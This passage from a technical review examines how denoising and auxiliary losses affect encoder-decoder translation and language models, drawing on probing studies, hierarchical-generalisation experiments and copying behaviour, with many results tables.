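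### Separating the encoder loss from the decoder loss

Concurrent denoising makes it possible to add an encoder loss without adding text, because the encoder and decoder restore the same masked sentence. In *Language-Aware Multilingual Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Learning*, Xu, Maillard and Goswami combined it with intra-distillation, which runs each example through the model twice with different parts switched off and penalises differences between the outputs. This is close to the consistency penalties that improved translation in the smaller experiments. They reported average BLEU scores for translation from eight African languages into English:

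| Losses added to translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 15.94 |
| Decoder denoising | 16.75 |
| Encoder and decoder denoising | 17.29 |
| Intra-distillation without denoising | 17.15 |
| Intra-distillation with both denoising losses | 18.69 |

The encoder loss, a form of token recovery, added 0.54 points on the same sentences. This is similar to the gain from Token Drop's auxiliary losses and is one of the few large multilingual results obtained with the text held constant. The two versions may also differ slightly in the decoder's loss, because concurrent denoising computes it only on masked words and standard denoising computes it on every word.

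Intra-distillation on the translated pairs gained almost as much as both denoising losses did with up to 3 million extra sentences per language. But the two methods seem to help in different ways, because combining them gained 2.75 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

With fifteen languages and a 418-million-parameter model, the benefit of concurrent denoising depended strongly on how much translated text a language had. It raised scores for translation into English from 24.45 to 28.21 for languages with fewer than 100,000 translated pairs. Scores fell from 39.87 to 39.23 for languages with more than a million pairs, and from 35.20 to 34.88 for those in between. Intra-distillation recovered about half of the loss for the largest languages. Xu, Maillard and Goswami note that *No Language Left Behind* had found a similar pattern. They suggest that the smaller experiment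 showed no such losses because the model had enough capacity for both tasks.

### Model size and subject matter

If capacity is the problem, a larger model should benefit more from denoising. In *When Does Monolingual Data Help Multilingual Translation*, Baziotis, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with models of 90 million, 370 million and 1.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on ML50, a collection of translations between English and 50 other languages, and added up to 5 million Wikipedia sentences per language. One version of each model used these sentences for denoising with MASS, and another used them for back-translation. The table gives average COMET scores on ML50's test set, mostly news and talks, and on FLORES, which is Wikipedia text.

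| Parameters | Test set | Translated pairs only | With denoising | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | ML50 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| 370 million | ML50 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| 1.6 billion | ML50 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| 90 million | FLORES | 72.4 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| 370 million | FLORES | 77.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| 1.6 billion | FLORES | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Measured by COMET, denoising lowered the smallest model's score on ML50 by a point and raised the largest model's by 1.9 points. On FLORES, it made little difference to the smallest model but raised the largest model's score by 3.6 points, as much as back-translation did. BLEU is less favourable to denoising on FLORES, where the largest model scored 21.0 with translated pairs only, 23.7 with denoising and 26.9 with back-translation. Baziotis and colleagues caution that nobody has established how reliable COMET is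 for languages with little data, so the claim that denoising catches up with back-translation is safer for ML50, where both metrics support it. By both metrics, denoising also becomes more useful as the model grows.

Their explanation is that back-translated pairs resemble the main task, while denoising is a different and harder task that a small model learns poorly or that interferes with translation. This fits the theoretical concern that auxiliary losses compete for shared parameters, although they didn't measure the gradients. It may also help explain why many of the gains in the earlier experiments were small, since those models mostly had fewer than 400 million parameters. But BLISS-style losses use no extra text, and none of these studies tested whether they also improve with scale.

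Denoising also helps most when the extra text resembles the test text. For the 370-million-parameter model and the languages with the least data, it raised BLEU for translation into English by 3.2 points on ML50 and by 7.0 on FLORES, which has the same subject matter as the extra text. For the languages with the most data, it lowered BLEU for translation out of English by about half a point on both test sets. Denoising therefore doesn't protect a model from domain shift in general.

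Back-translation depended even more than denoising on how well the extra text matched the test. When Baziotis and colleagues replaced some of the Wikipedia sentences with news and web text, back-translation's average score on a news test rose from 21.2 to 23.2 BLEU, while denoising's rose only from 19.5 to 19.8. They think earlier studies, including the one by Wang, Zhai and Hassan, found gains everywhere because they used fewer languages and drew the translations, the extra text and the tests from similar sources.

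They also found that MASS slightly outperformed BART, by an average of 0.3 to 0.8 BLEU on four test sets, which reverses Cheng and colleagues' ranking. This is possibly because BART also trains the decoder to copy words left intact in the input. The best denoising loss probably depends on the languages and the details of the corruption, and neither study reports repeated training runs for this comparison.

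Extra text may help even without corruption. *Improving Low-Resource Morphological Inflection via Self-Supervised Objectives* (2025) reports experiments on producing word forms, such as "fed" from "feed". The models trained jointly on this task and a self-supervised loss, which used either corrupted words or clean words that the model only had to copy. In one setting with very few labelled examples, copying beat the best denoising method by 4.56 percentage points of accuracy, but denoising clearly did better on other data sets. Most of the translation studies lack a control like copying, which uses the same extra text without corrupting it.

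### Denoising in recent encoder-decoder language models

Most large language models have only a decoder and learn to predict the next token. Since 2025, several groups have returned to encoder-decoder language models, so the question of whether to pre-train with denoising now arises at a much larger scale. The main alternative is prefix language modelling, in which the encoder reads the beginning of an uncorrupted text and the decoder continues it.

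Older evidence favoured denoising. Google's T5 (2019) used span corruption, which hides short stretches of text and trains the decoder to generate them. According to *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), an encoder-decoder with this objective did best across the tasks in T5's original comparison. *UL2* (2022) mixed denoising objectives of different difficulty and reported better results than both T5-style and next-token training on all nine tasks it tested.

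Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, compared UL2's mixture with prefix language modelling. They built encoder-decoder models, now known as T5Gemma, from Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 models and continued training them on up to 2 trillion tokens. They tried seven combinations of encoder and decoder size. Prefix modelling scored higher on general benchmarks in four of the seven before instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and in five afterwards. Its largest advantage was 4 points, in the model with a 2-billion-parameter encoder and decoder. UL2 did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests for which they used the encoder's vectors for classification. After instruction tuning, UL2 scored higher on these tests in six of the seven combinations, usually by 1 to 2 points.

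This comparison is seriously confounded because the models with prefix modelling also learned by distillation, from the probabilities a stronger model assigned to each token, while the UL2 models didn't. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) removed much of this uncertainty in *T5Gemma 2* by adding distillation to UL2. The scores are averages over general benchmarks, measured before instruction tuning.

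| Objective | 270 million parameters each in encoder and decoder | 1 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix modelling with distillation | 30.1 | 38.8 |
| UL2 with distillation | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| UL2 without distillation | 30.6 | 39.8 |

When both objectives used distillation, UL2 led by 0.4 and 1.4 points. The group chose UL2 without distillation for the released models because loading the stronger model's probabilities added substantial overhead and brought little benefit. The table has no row for prefix modelling without distillation, and the comparison stops at 1 billion parameters each for the encoder and decoder. In the first T5Gemma study, prefix modelling's clearest advantages appeared in larger models and after instruction tuning, so the newer result doesn't establish which objective is better in those settings.

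UL2 also only partly resembles the denoising objectives in the earlier experiments. Four of T5Gemma 2's five text tasks hide 15% or 50% of the tokens, spread over many separate spans. The fifth, which has the largest share of the mixture, hides a single span covering three quarters of the text. When that span falls at the end, the task is the same as prefix modelling. None of the five tasks swaps, misspells or replaces words, and the benchmarks test reasoning, knowledge, code and translation on ordinary input. A higher average score is therefore not direct evidence that the model tolerates typing errors better.

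Combining prefix modelling with UL2 proved difficult. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues averaged the parameters of a prefix model and a UL2 model, and the averaged model was about as good or much worse. Switching from prefix modelling to UL2 for the last 10% of training generally lowered the scores. Switching from UL2 to prefix modelling improved performance after instruction tuning, but lowered the scores before tuning and on SuperGLUE. They left joint training on both objectives, which worked best in translation, for future work.

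Other recent projects have moved away from denoising without testing it. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) compares the two architectures at several sizes but, for simplicity, mainly uses next-token and prefix prediction. *Block-Based Double Decoders* addresses the inefficiency of span corruption, which at the usual rate of 15% gives the decoder nothing to predict for most of each text. Its hypothesis is that another objective could match span corruption's results without this waste.

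## What probing shows about the encoder's representations

Translation scores measure only a model's output, so they can't show how a restoring loss changes the encoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BLISS helps because its encoder preserves more linguistic knowledge, and they tested this by probing. Probes detect changes, mainly in how the encoder represents word order. But where researchers also measured performance on actual tasks, probe scores predicted it poorly.

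### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from the vectors of an already trained model. To test for tense, for example, a researcher collects sentences labelled "past" or "present", runs them through the encoder and trains the classifier on the resulting vectors. Probes for whole sentences often use the average of the encoder's vectors:

$$v=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}h_i,\qquad p(z\mid v)=\text{softmax}\big(g(v)\big)$$

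Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $z$ is the property and $g$ is the classifier. Training updates $g$ and leaves the encoder frozen. High accuracy on new sentences means that $g$ can decode $z$ from $v$.

Some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself, which can memorise which words go with which labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a way to check for this by giving each word a meaningless label and training the same probe to predict it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on the meaningless ones has a selectivity of only 20 points. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that nonlinear probes often have high accuracy but low selectivity.

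The model may also not use the information a probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data designed so that a particular linguistic property never affected the answer. Probes still recovered that property, sometimes with about 80% accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats probe accuracy as evidence that information is present, not that the model depends on it. A low score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different classifier or layer might have given a higher one.

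### BLISS's ten probes

Zhang and colleagues compared two English-German encoders, one from plain training and one from BLISS, on ten probing tasks from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). They averaged each encoder's top-layer vectors and trained a classifier with a hidden layer of 256 units for each task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, along with the score for always guessing the most common answer.

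| What the probe predicts | Constant guess | Plain training | BLISS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 93.1 | 94.0 | +0.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 42.7 | 41.9 | −0.8 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 | +2.3 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 73.5 | 75.3 | +1.8 |
| Presence of two swapped neighbouring words | 50.0 | 69.3 | 71.8 | +2.5 |
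| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 77.0 | 77.5 | +0.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 77.3 | 78.4 | +1.1 |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 75.0 | 75.2 | +0.2 |
| Presence of a replaced noun or verb | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 | +0.2 |
| Presence of two swapped clauses | 50.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 | +1.1 |

The two columns average 66.2 and 67.2, although the paper's text gives 65.1 and 66.2. The improvement is about one point either way, and the largest gains are on word order and syntax.

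Each test set has 10,000 sentences, so the choice of sentences alone gives most of these differences a standard error of up to about 0.6 points. The changes in word content, tense and object number are therefore too small to be informative. Scores also vary between training runs, and the paper reports only one score per encoder. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) ran the same ten probes on three copies of an ordinary masked language model. The standard deviation was 4.1 points for main phrases, 1.4 for tree depth and 0.6 for swapped words. Given that much variation, only BLISS's gain on swapped words is reasonably secure.

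Swap detection is also the probe closest to BLISS's position prediction, so one would expect a higher score. But Zhang and colleagues didn't probe an encoder trained with augmentation alone, or one with either loss removed. The probes therefore can't show whether the restoring losses caused the gain.

The probe for replaced words also resembles BLISS's training, yet both encoders scored at chance. Conneau and colleagues chose replacements that occur next to their neighbours about as often as the original words do, such as "a spoonful" for "a ploy". People detected the changes with 81% accuracy. BLISS's random replacements are usually more obvious, so learning to restore them may not help with subtler ones. Averaging could also make a replacement hard to detect, since one word contributes only a small part of the sentence vector.

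### Similar probe gains without better task scores

In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about...*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained BERT with five objectives on the same text. One objective used the same kinds of damage as BLISS, moving 10% of the tokens within the sentence and replacing another 10% with random ones. The model had to detect the damaged tokens but not restore them. Three other objectives were deliberately unhelpful, such as predicting the sum of a hidden token's character codes, modulo 5. The last column gives the average score after fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

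| Training objective | Tree depth | Main phrases | Swapped words | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name masked tokens | 41.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 | 79.8 |
| Detect moved and random tokens | 45.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 | 79.8 |
| Predict a masked token's first character | 43.4 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 76.7 |
| Predict the sum of character codes | 43.3 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| Predict random labels | 39.6 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 56.4 |

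Detecting damaged tokens improved the same three probes as BLISS did, and by more, without changing the GLUE average. Even the character-code objective beat ordinary masking on tree depth and main phrases, though it lowered the GLUE average by 4.6 points. Tree depth is an especially poor guide to GLUE performance. The model trained on random labels scored within 2 points of the masked model on this probe, but 23 points lower on GLUE. BLISS's gain of 2.3 points on tree depth is therefore weak evidence that it improves how the encoder represents grammar.

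Sinha and colleagues found something similar by changing the training text instead of the objective. They trained RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, on sentences in which every word had moved. The tree-depth score still rose, from 36.0 to 40.2. The score for detecting swapped words fell from 81.8 to 58.4, so that probe does detect knowledge of word order. After fine-tuning on normal text, the shuffled model trailed the ordinary one by an average of only 3.3 points on their accuracy-based tasks. On PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to depend on word order, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the ordinary model.

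These results don't mean that word order is unimportant, because fine-tuning can teach the model the order a task requires. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text too, accuracy dropped on most tasks. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that some order had survived the shuffling, because Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into subwords, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. On a group of harder tasks, including working out what a pronoun refers to, the shuffled model was 8.1 points behind on average. In translation, the main loss already trains the model on normally ordered sentences, so an extra loss about order may add less.

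### Predicting positions in images, speech and text

The best results from using position as a training signal come from outside text. In *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy*, Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues (2022) divided images into patches, removed all position information and trained a Transformer encoder to predict where each patch belonged. They made the task harder by letting the model attend to only some of the patches. They then restored the position information and fine-tuned the encoder to classify images.

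With pre-training, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from the 73.4% of ordinary training to 84.0%, but the pre-trained model had made 2,000 extra passes over the data. On the larger ImageNet collection, it made fewer passes in total than the baseline (250 against 300), and accuracy still rose from 81.8% to 83.0%. A similar method raised accuracy on short spoken commands from 91.9% to 94.2%. Restoring the content of hidden patches worked about as well, reaching 84.5% on CIFAR-100 and 82.7% on ImageNet after a similar amount of training.

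Zhai and colleagues got 84.0% on ImageNet by averaging the outputs of the position model and the content model, and they take this as a sign that the models learned different things from the two objectives. This would support BLISS's use of both objectives, but averaging two separately trained models often helps anyway. Zhai and colleagues didn't test the models on noisy inputs or on text, and they write that it isn't entirely clear why fine-tuning benefits. They note that the method isn't designed to produce features a linear classifier can separate, so an encoder that fine-tunes well could still score poorly on a simple probe.

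For text, Panda, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried an easier task in *Shuffled-token Detection for Refining Pre-trained RoBERTa*. They shuffled 15% of the words in Wikipedia paragraphs and trained RoBERTa for up to 1,000 more steps to label each token as moved or not. The model's correlation with human judgements of grammaticality on CoLA, one of the GLUE tasks, rose from 0.557 to 0.621. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) rose from 66.1% to 70.4%, but its accuracy on sentiment fell from 94.6% to 92.0%.

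Those gains may be due to chance, because Panda and colleagues report only one score per task and scores can vary between fine-tuning runs. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned their ordinary model five times, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.21 on CoLA and 3.1 percentage points on RTE. Panda and colleagues also report no tests on noisy text.

### Different encoders, similar translations

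The most relevant evidence on translation comes from the 2021 comparison of pre-training objectives by Baziotis and colleagues. They trained encoder-decoder models to reconstruct English and German sentences after masking 35% of the words, replacing 35% with plausible alternatives, or shuffling words locally. They then used a linear probe to predict the original token at each corrupted position. Higher perplexity means worse predictions, and choosing evenly among 92 tokens would give a perplexity of 92.

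Each model was fine-tuned on about 275,000 English-German pairs. Separately, each was trained for unsupervised translation, in which a model learns from its own back-translations without human-translated pairs. The last two columns give BLEU on the same news test.

| Pre-training | Probe perplexity at damaged places | Fine-tuned on pairs | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.2 | – |
| Masking | 257 | 33.3 | 25.6 |
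| Masking, with masked-token loss on the encoder | 92 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| Shuffling | 1,275 | 31.6 | 17.1 |
| Replacement | 1,816 | 33.9 | 23.3 |
| Replacement, with the encoder as generator | 1,233 | 34.2 | 24.1 |
| Replacement, with detection loss on the encoder | 1,236 | 32.9 | 22.8 |

Adding the masked-token loss cut the probe's perplexity by almost two thirds but raised the fine-tuned score by only 0.1 BLEU. With replacement, two changes to the training lowered the perplexity by nearly the same amount, but one raised the fine-tuned score by 0.3 BLEU and the other lowered it by 1.0. These scores are averages of three runs with standard errors of 0.1 or less, so a more accurate probe doesn't guarantee better translation.

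For shuffled words, the high perplexity indicates that the encoder mostly passed on each word in its new position, leaving the decoder to restore the order. The encoder's vectors may still have contained some information about the shuffling, since some misplaced tokens, mostly punctuation marks, formed separate clusters when the vectors were plotted.

Baziotis and colleagues also tested whether the decoder used the encoder's vectors at corrupted positions by setting those vectors to zero. Doing so raised the reconstruction loss from 1.46 to 2.69 with masking alone, and from 1.42 to 3.37 with an added masked-token loss on the encoder, so the added loss made the decoder rely more on the encoder's repairs. This is direct evidence that an encoder loss can shift restoration from the decoder to the encoder, a benefit that theory allows but does not guarantee. But the added loss barely improved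 reconstruction (from 1.46 to 1.42) or translation into German. It helped somewhat more with scarcer, lower-quality data, raising Nepali-English from 10.2 to 10.8 BLEU and Sinhala-English from 10.0 to 10.4.

With replacement, zeroing the vectors slightly lowered the loss, from 1.55 to 1.49. The decoder had learned to ignore the replaced words.

Fine-tuning on translated pairs seems to remove most of the differences between encoders. When Baziotis and colleagues reset one part of a pre-trained model and retrained only that part, every model recovered better from a reset encoder than from a reset decoder. Unsupervised translation depends more on the pre-trained model, and masking beat shuffling by 8.5 points on that task. The model trained on shuffled inputs was also the worst at matching sentences with their translations by comparing encoder vectors. But the two models that did best at matching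 weren't the best at unsupervised translation. Baziotis and colleagues suggest that masking also helps by teaching the decoder to copy visible words, which is useful for names and dates.

### Do the probes explain robustness?

No one has shown that better probe scores explain BLISS's robustness, but one pattern suggests the two may be linked. BLISS improved scores on the probe for swapped words but not on the one for replaced words, and in its noise tests, removing a restoring loss had less effect with replaced words than with shuffled ones. Both results could reflect practice with shuffled sentences. The swap probe, the shuffling test and the training all corrupt word order in nearly the same way, so their agreement is little evidence of how the model handles misspellings or speech-recognition errors.

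A stronger test would probe encoders trained with augmentation alone, with each restoring loss, and with both losses, and compare their probing scores with how well they translate naturally noisy text. If the two rose together, researchers could use the method of *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to remove the relevant information from the encoder's vectors and measure the effect on translation. If removing information about original positions eliminated BLISS's advantage on noisy text but left translation of clean text mostly unchanged, that would be good evidence that the information makes the model more robust.

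## Experiments on which rules denoising teaches a model

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so it can't show which rule the model applies to a new sentence. A more direct test is to train a model on examples that fit two rules, then give it sentences for which the rules give different answers. In these tests, encoder-decoder models with denoising pre-training mostly follow grammatical structure, while small models without it mostly follow word order. Denoising also has effects largely unrelated to grammar. It teaches models to copy their input, which helps with summaries and can hurt translations, and random masking limits overfitting when text is scarce.

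### One training set, two rules

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "have", to the front. "My zebras have amused some walrus who has waited" becomes "Have my zebras amused some walrus who has waited?" Two rules give this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires identifying the words in the relative clause ("who has waited"). The rules disagree when the relative clause belongs to the subject, as in "My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten".

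| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Move the main auxiliary | Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten? |

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, trained models on 100,000 examples of this kind. About half were statements paired with questions, and none of these statements had a relative clause on the subject, so both rules always gave the right question. In the other half, the model only had to copy a statement. These statements included relative clauses on the subject, so the model saw such sentences in training but never their question forms. The test set had 10,000 statements on which the rules disagree. In English, each has one negative and one positive auxiliary, so the first word of the output shows which one the model moved. A model scores 100% if it always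 follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule.

In a second task, models turn active sentences into passive ones. Given "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", the hierarchical rule moves the object ("her quail") to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun phrase ("my unicorns").

### Denoising pre-training and grammatical structure

Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned T5, BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, all of which had been pretrained to restore corrupted text. For comparison, they trained one-layer models from scratch. Every model scored at least 93% on new sentences of the types it had been trained on. For test sentences where the rules disagreed, the table gives the percentage in which the model moved the right auxiliary or noun.

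| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model from scratch | 11 | 33 | 5 | 44 |
| Transformer from scratch | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| T5 | 87 | – | 100 | – |
| mT5 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BART | 96 | – | 100 | – |
| mBART | 59 | 82 | 80 | 98 |

The pre-trained models were also much larger. To separate the effect of size from that of pre-training, Mueller and colleagues replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones and trained the same networks for up to 500 epochs. Their best scores were 38% to 50% on questions and 25% to 50% on passives. Each question has only two auxiliaries to choose from, so these models did no better than guessing. Size alone evidently doesn't produce the hierarchical rule.

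Mueller and colleagues checked whether mT5's pre-training text contained examples that could reveal the correct rule. They searched 118 million English sentences from the training data for a statement next to the same sentence in question form, with at least two auxiliaries. They found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted both rules. They estimated that all of the English training data contained about two pairs that fitted only one of the rules. The models therefore probably learned about clauses from ordinary text and applied that knowledge to the new task.

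After training to turn active English sentences into passive ones, mT5 also moved the right noun in German sentences, but it left the verb in the English position and the nouns in the wrong grammatical case. It seems to have learned a series of steps rather than a general relation between active and passive sentences.

The experiment can't show that denoising matters more than the text itself, because it includes no model trained on the same text with a different objective. Mueller and colleagues suspect that T5's objective, which restores only the missing spans, works better than BART's, which reconstructs the full text, but they say the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. BART chose the right auxiliary in English more often than T5, although T5 models more reliably produced the whole sentence correctly.

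Results for models trained from scratch vary more than the table shows. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) also reports that these models tend to follow linear rules, but in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) even a plain Transformer tended to follow the hierarchical rule for German questions and for passives. Pre-training is therefore not always necessary for a model to learn the hierarchical rule.

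### Training a model to predict its input

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, removed pre-training from the comparison and varied the loss instead. They trained small Transformers from scratch on question formation and four similar tasks. In their language-modelling setup, a statement and its question form one sequence, and the model predicts every token from the preceding ones. If the first $n$ of $N$ tokens are the input, the loss is

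$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i})\;-\sum_{i=n+1}^{N}\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i})$$

For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the first sum covers 11 tokens, including the full stop and a marker that requests a question, and the second covers the 10 tokens of the question. An ordinary encoder-decoder model trains only on the second sum, and so does a prefix language model, which has a single stack like the language model. If each input token can attend only to earlier ones (causal attention), the prefix model differs from the language model only in having no loss on the input.

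On English questions, models trained with language modelling chose the right auxiliary 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth, width and number of attention heads of models trained with the other objectives, but none averaged more than 60%. The best of these was a 12-layer prefix model with causal attention, which scored 100% in three of its five runs. The encoder-decoder model did not reach 100% in any run. A recurrent network likewise learned the hierarchical rule when it had to predict its input as well as the output, but not when it predicted only the output.

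The encoder-decoder model did well on one task, changing past-tense sentences to the present, where the verb must agree with its subject ("my zebra by the yaks swims"). It may have used the shortcut of making the verb agree with the first noun, which is always the subject in this data set. A linear probe identified the grammatical category of each word with 99% accuracy from the language model's vectors, but only 50% from the encoder-decoder's.

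These results are encouraging for auxiliary losses on the input. The loss on the input can change which rule the model learns, even though it adds no information about how to form a question. It isn't always needed, since the causal prefix model matched the language model at some depths on German questions and on passives without any loss on its input.

An encoder-decoder model can't use the same loss directly. Its encoder receives the whole sentence, so predicting an intact token only requires copying it. Copying doesn't seem to be enough, because half of the training examples already required the model to copy a statement, and it still didn't learn the hierarchical rule. Recovering tokens from a corrupted input would be harder and closer to language modelling, so it is a plausible substitute. Ahuja and colleagues didn't test this. Their only masked objective hid auxiliaries in the question,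 not in the statement, and it didn't lead to the hierarchical rule on questions.

They argue that language modelling helps because the hierarchical rule is simpler when the model has to account for whole sentences. Moving the first auxiliary is the easier rule for choosing one word, but a grammar that generates every word without using clauses needs many more rules. They measured this on a task that uses only verb agreement. Each grammar's overall score is the sum of its simplicity (the logarithm of its prior probability) and its fit to the training sentences (the log-likelihood). Higher (less negative) scores are better.

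| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Any word category may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has the best total, and a language model trained on that data chose the right verb form almost every time. With 12 types, the grammar without structure has the best total, and the trained model showed no preference between the two rules. Two data sets are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model learns structure from a loss on the input only if the inputs are varied enough.

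Ahuja and colleagues also found that a model can contain both rules at once. They took a partly trained language model that chose the right auxiliary 30% of the time and switched off some of its attention heads. Depending on which heads they switched off, the remaining network was either always right or always wrong. Both networks remained detectable for most of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the full model became perfect within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find the network that followed the linear rule. If developers know which wrong rule to expect, adding a modest number of examples that contradict it may therefore work better than using a new loss.

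All these sentences come from small artificial grammars. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies the method to real text, using two versions of Wikipedia in each of four languages. Both versions have the same number of tokens, but one contains no sentences that favour the hierarchical rule. Training separate models on each version, with either denoising or next-token prediction, would help separate the effect of the objective from that of the text.

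### Learning to copy from nonsense

Pre-training can also help when the text contains no language to learn. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, generated documents by picking words at random from a set of 5,000 made-up three-letter words. They trained T5's smallest architecture on 100,000 such examples and then fine-tuned it to write summaries. In one of their pre-training tasks, the model sees a document with a stretch masked and must reproduce the whole document. In a second version, it must produce only the masked words. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

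| Starting point | News (CNN/Daily Mail) | News (XSum) | Film reviews | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Nonsense, whole document restored | 34.5 | 20.8 | 11.8 | 36.2 |
| Nonsense, only masked words restored | 10.2 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 20.4 |
| Released T5, real text | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |

On CNN/Daily Mail and the basketball reports, pretraining a model to restore nonsense documents achieved on average about 90% of the released model's gain over random weights. On the other two datasets, where the summaries are much shorter, it achieved only about 25%. Pretraining on a different set of artificial tasks, such as copying the sentence that contains a keyword, achieved 95% and 37%.

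A model can't learn to predict the masked words, because they are random, but it can learn to copy the visible ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, nearly all the benefit of pre-training disappears when the target leaves out the visible words. A recurrent model with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.7 on the same news articles from random weights, and pre-training on nonsense barely changed that, which supports the copying explanation. But copying doesn't explain all of the benefit. On the basketball reports, Krishna and colleagues' model scored 33.7 after pre-training to generate the second half of a nonsense document from the first, although the halves are unrelated. They suggest that pre-training helps partly by giving the network better starting weights.

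The random-weights baseline is weak because both news sets had only 10,000 training examples. A translation model trained on millions of pairs needs better starting weights less. But the experiment shows why improvement after denoising isn't by itself evidence that the model has learned more about language. It also fits Baziotis and colleagues' suggestion that masking helps translation partly by teaching the decoder to copy names and dates.

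### Unwanted copying in translation

A model that has learned to copy may copy when it should translate. BART-style pre-training requires the decoder to copy about 65% of the tokens, whereas translation requires it to copy fewer than 10%. *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared two English-German models trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs, one starting from random weights and the other from mBART.

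| Model | BLEU | Output words copied from the source | Copied words absent from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 28.3 | 9.3% | 17.4% |
| mBART start | 29.4 | 10.8% | 27.6% |
| mBART start with copying penalty | 29.6 | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| Human reference | – | 8.5% | – |

After 100 training steps, the mBART model still copied 89% of its output words from the English, while the randomly initialised model copied none. Further training removed most, but not all, of this copying. Most of the extra copying involved proper nouns and titles. For example, the mBART model left "Marshal" in English in a sentence about a field marshal. Its translations were also less fluent, with a perplexity of 95.1 under a separate German language model, compared with 60.8 for the randomly initialised model.

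Liu and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every word that occurs in the source, except punctuation, by 0.7, so the model copies a word only when it gives that word a high probability. This lowered the perplexity to 62.3 and raised BLEU slightly.

This drawback is small compared with the benefit of pre-training when a model translates unfamiliar subjects. Liu and colleagues repeated a test by Müller and colleagues in which a model trained on medical text translates text from four other domains. Starting from mBART instead of random weights raised the average score from 11.4 to 17.6 BLEU, and adjusting the amount of copying raised it to 18.3. For software manuals, the best setting encouraged copying, with a factor of 1.2, because many terms in those texts stay the same in translation. But mBART is much larger than the randomly initialised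 model and had learned from far more text, so the 6.2-point gain can't be attributed to the denoising objective alone.

An auxiliary loss on the encoder should carry less of this risk. In BLISS, for instance, the decoder never has to reproduce the source sentence.

### Repeated training on limited text

Whether the denoising objective or the corrupted input does most of the work has also been in dispute since 2025 for masked diffusion language models. These aren't encoder-decoder models. A single Transformer reads a text in which a random share $r$ of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all, is masked, and it predicts the masked tokens from the context on both sides. If $M$ is the set of masked places, the loss is

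$$L=-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

To generate text, the model starts with only masks and fills them in over several steps. The usual alternative is next-token prediction.

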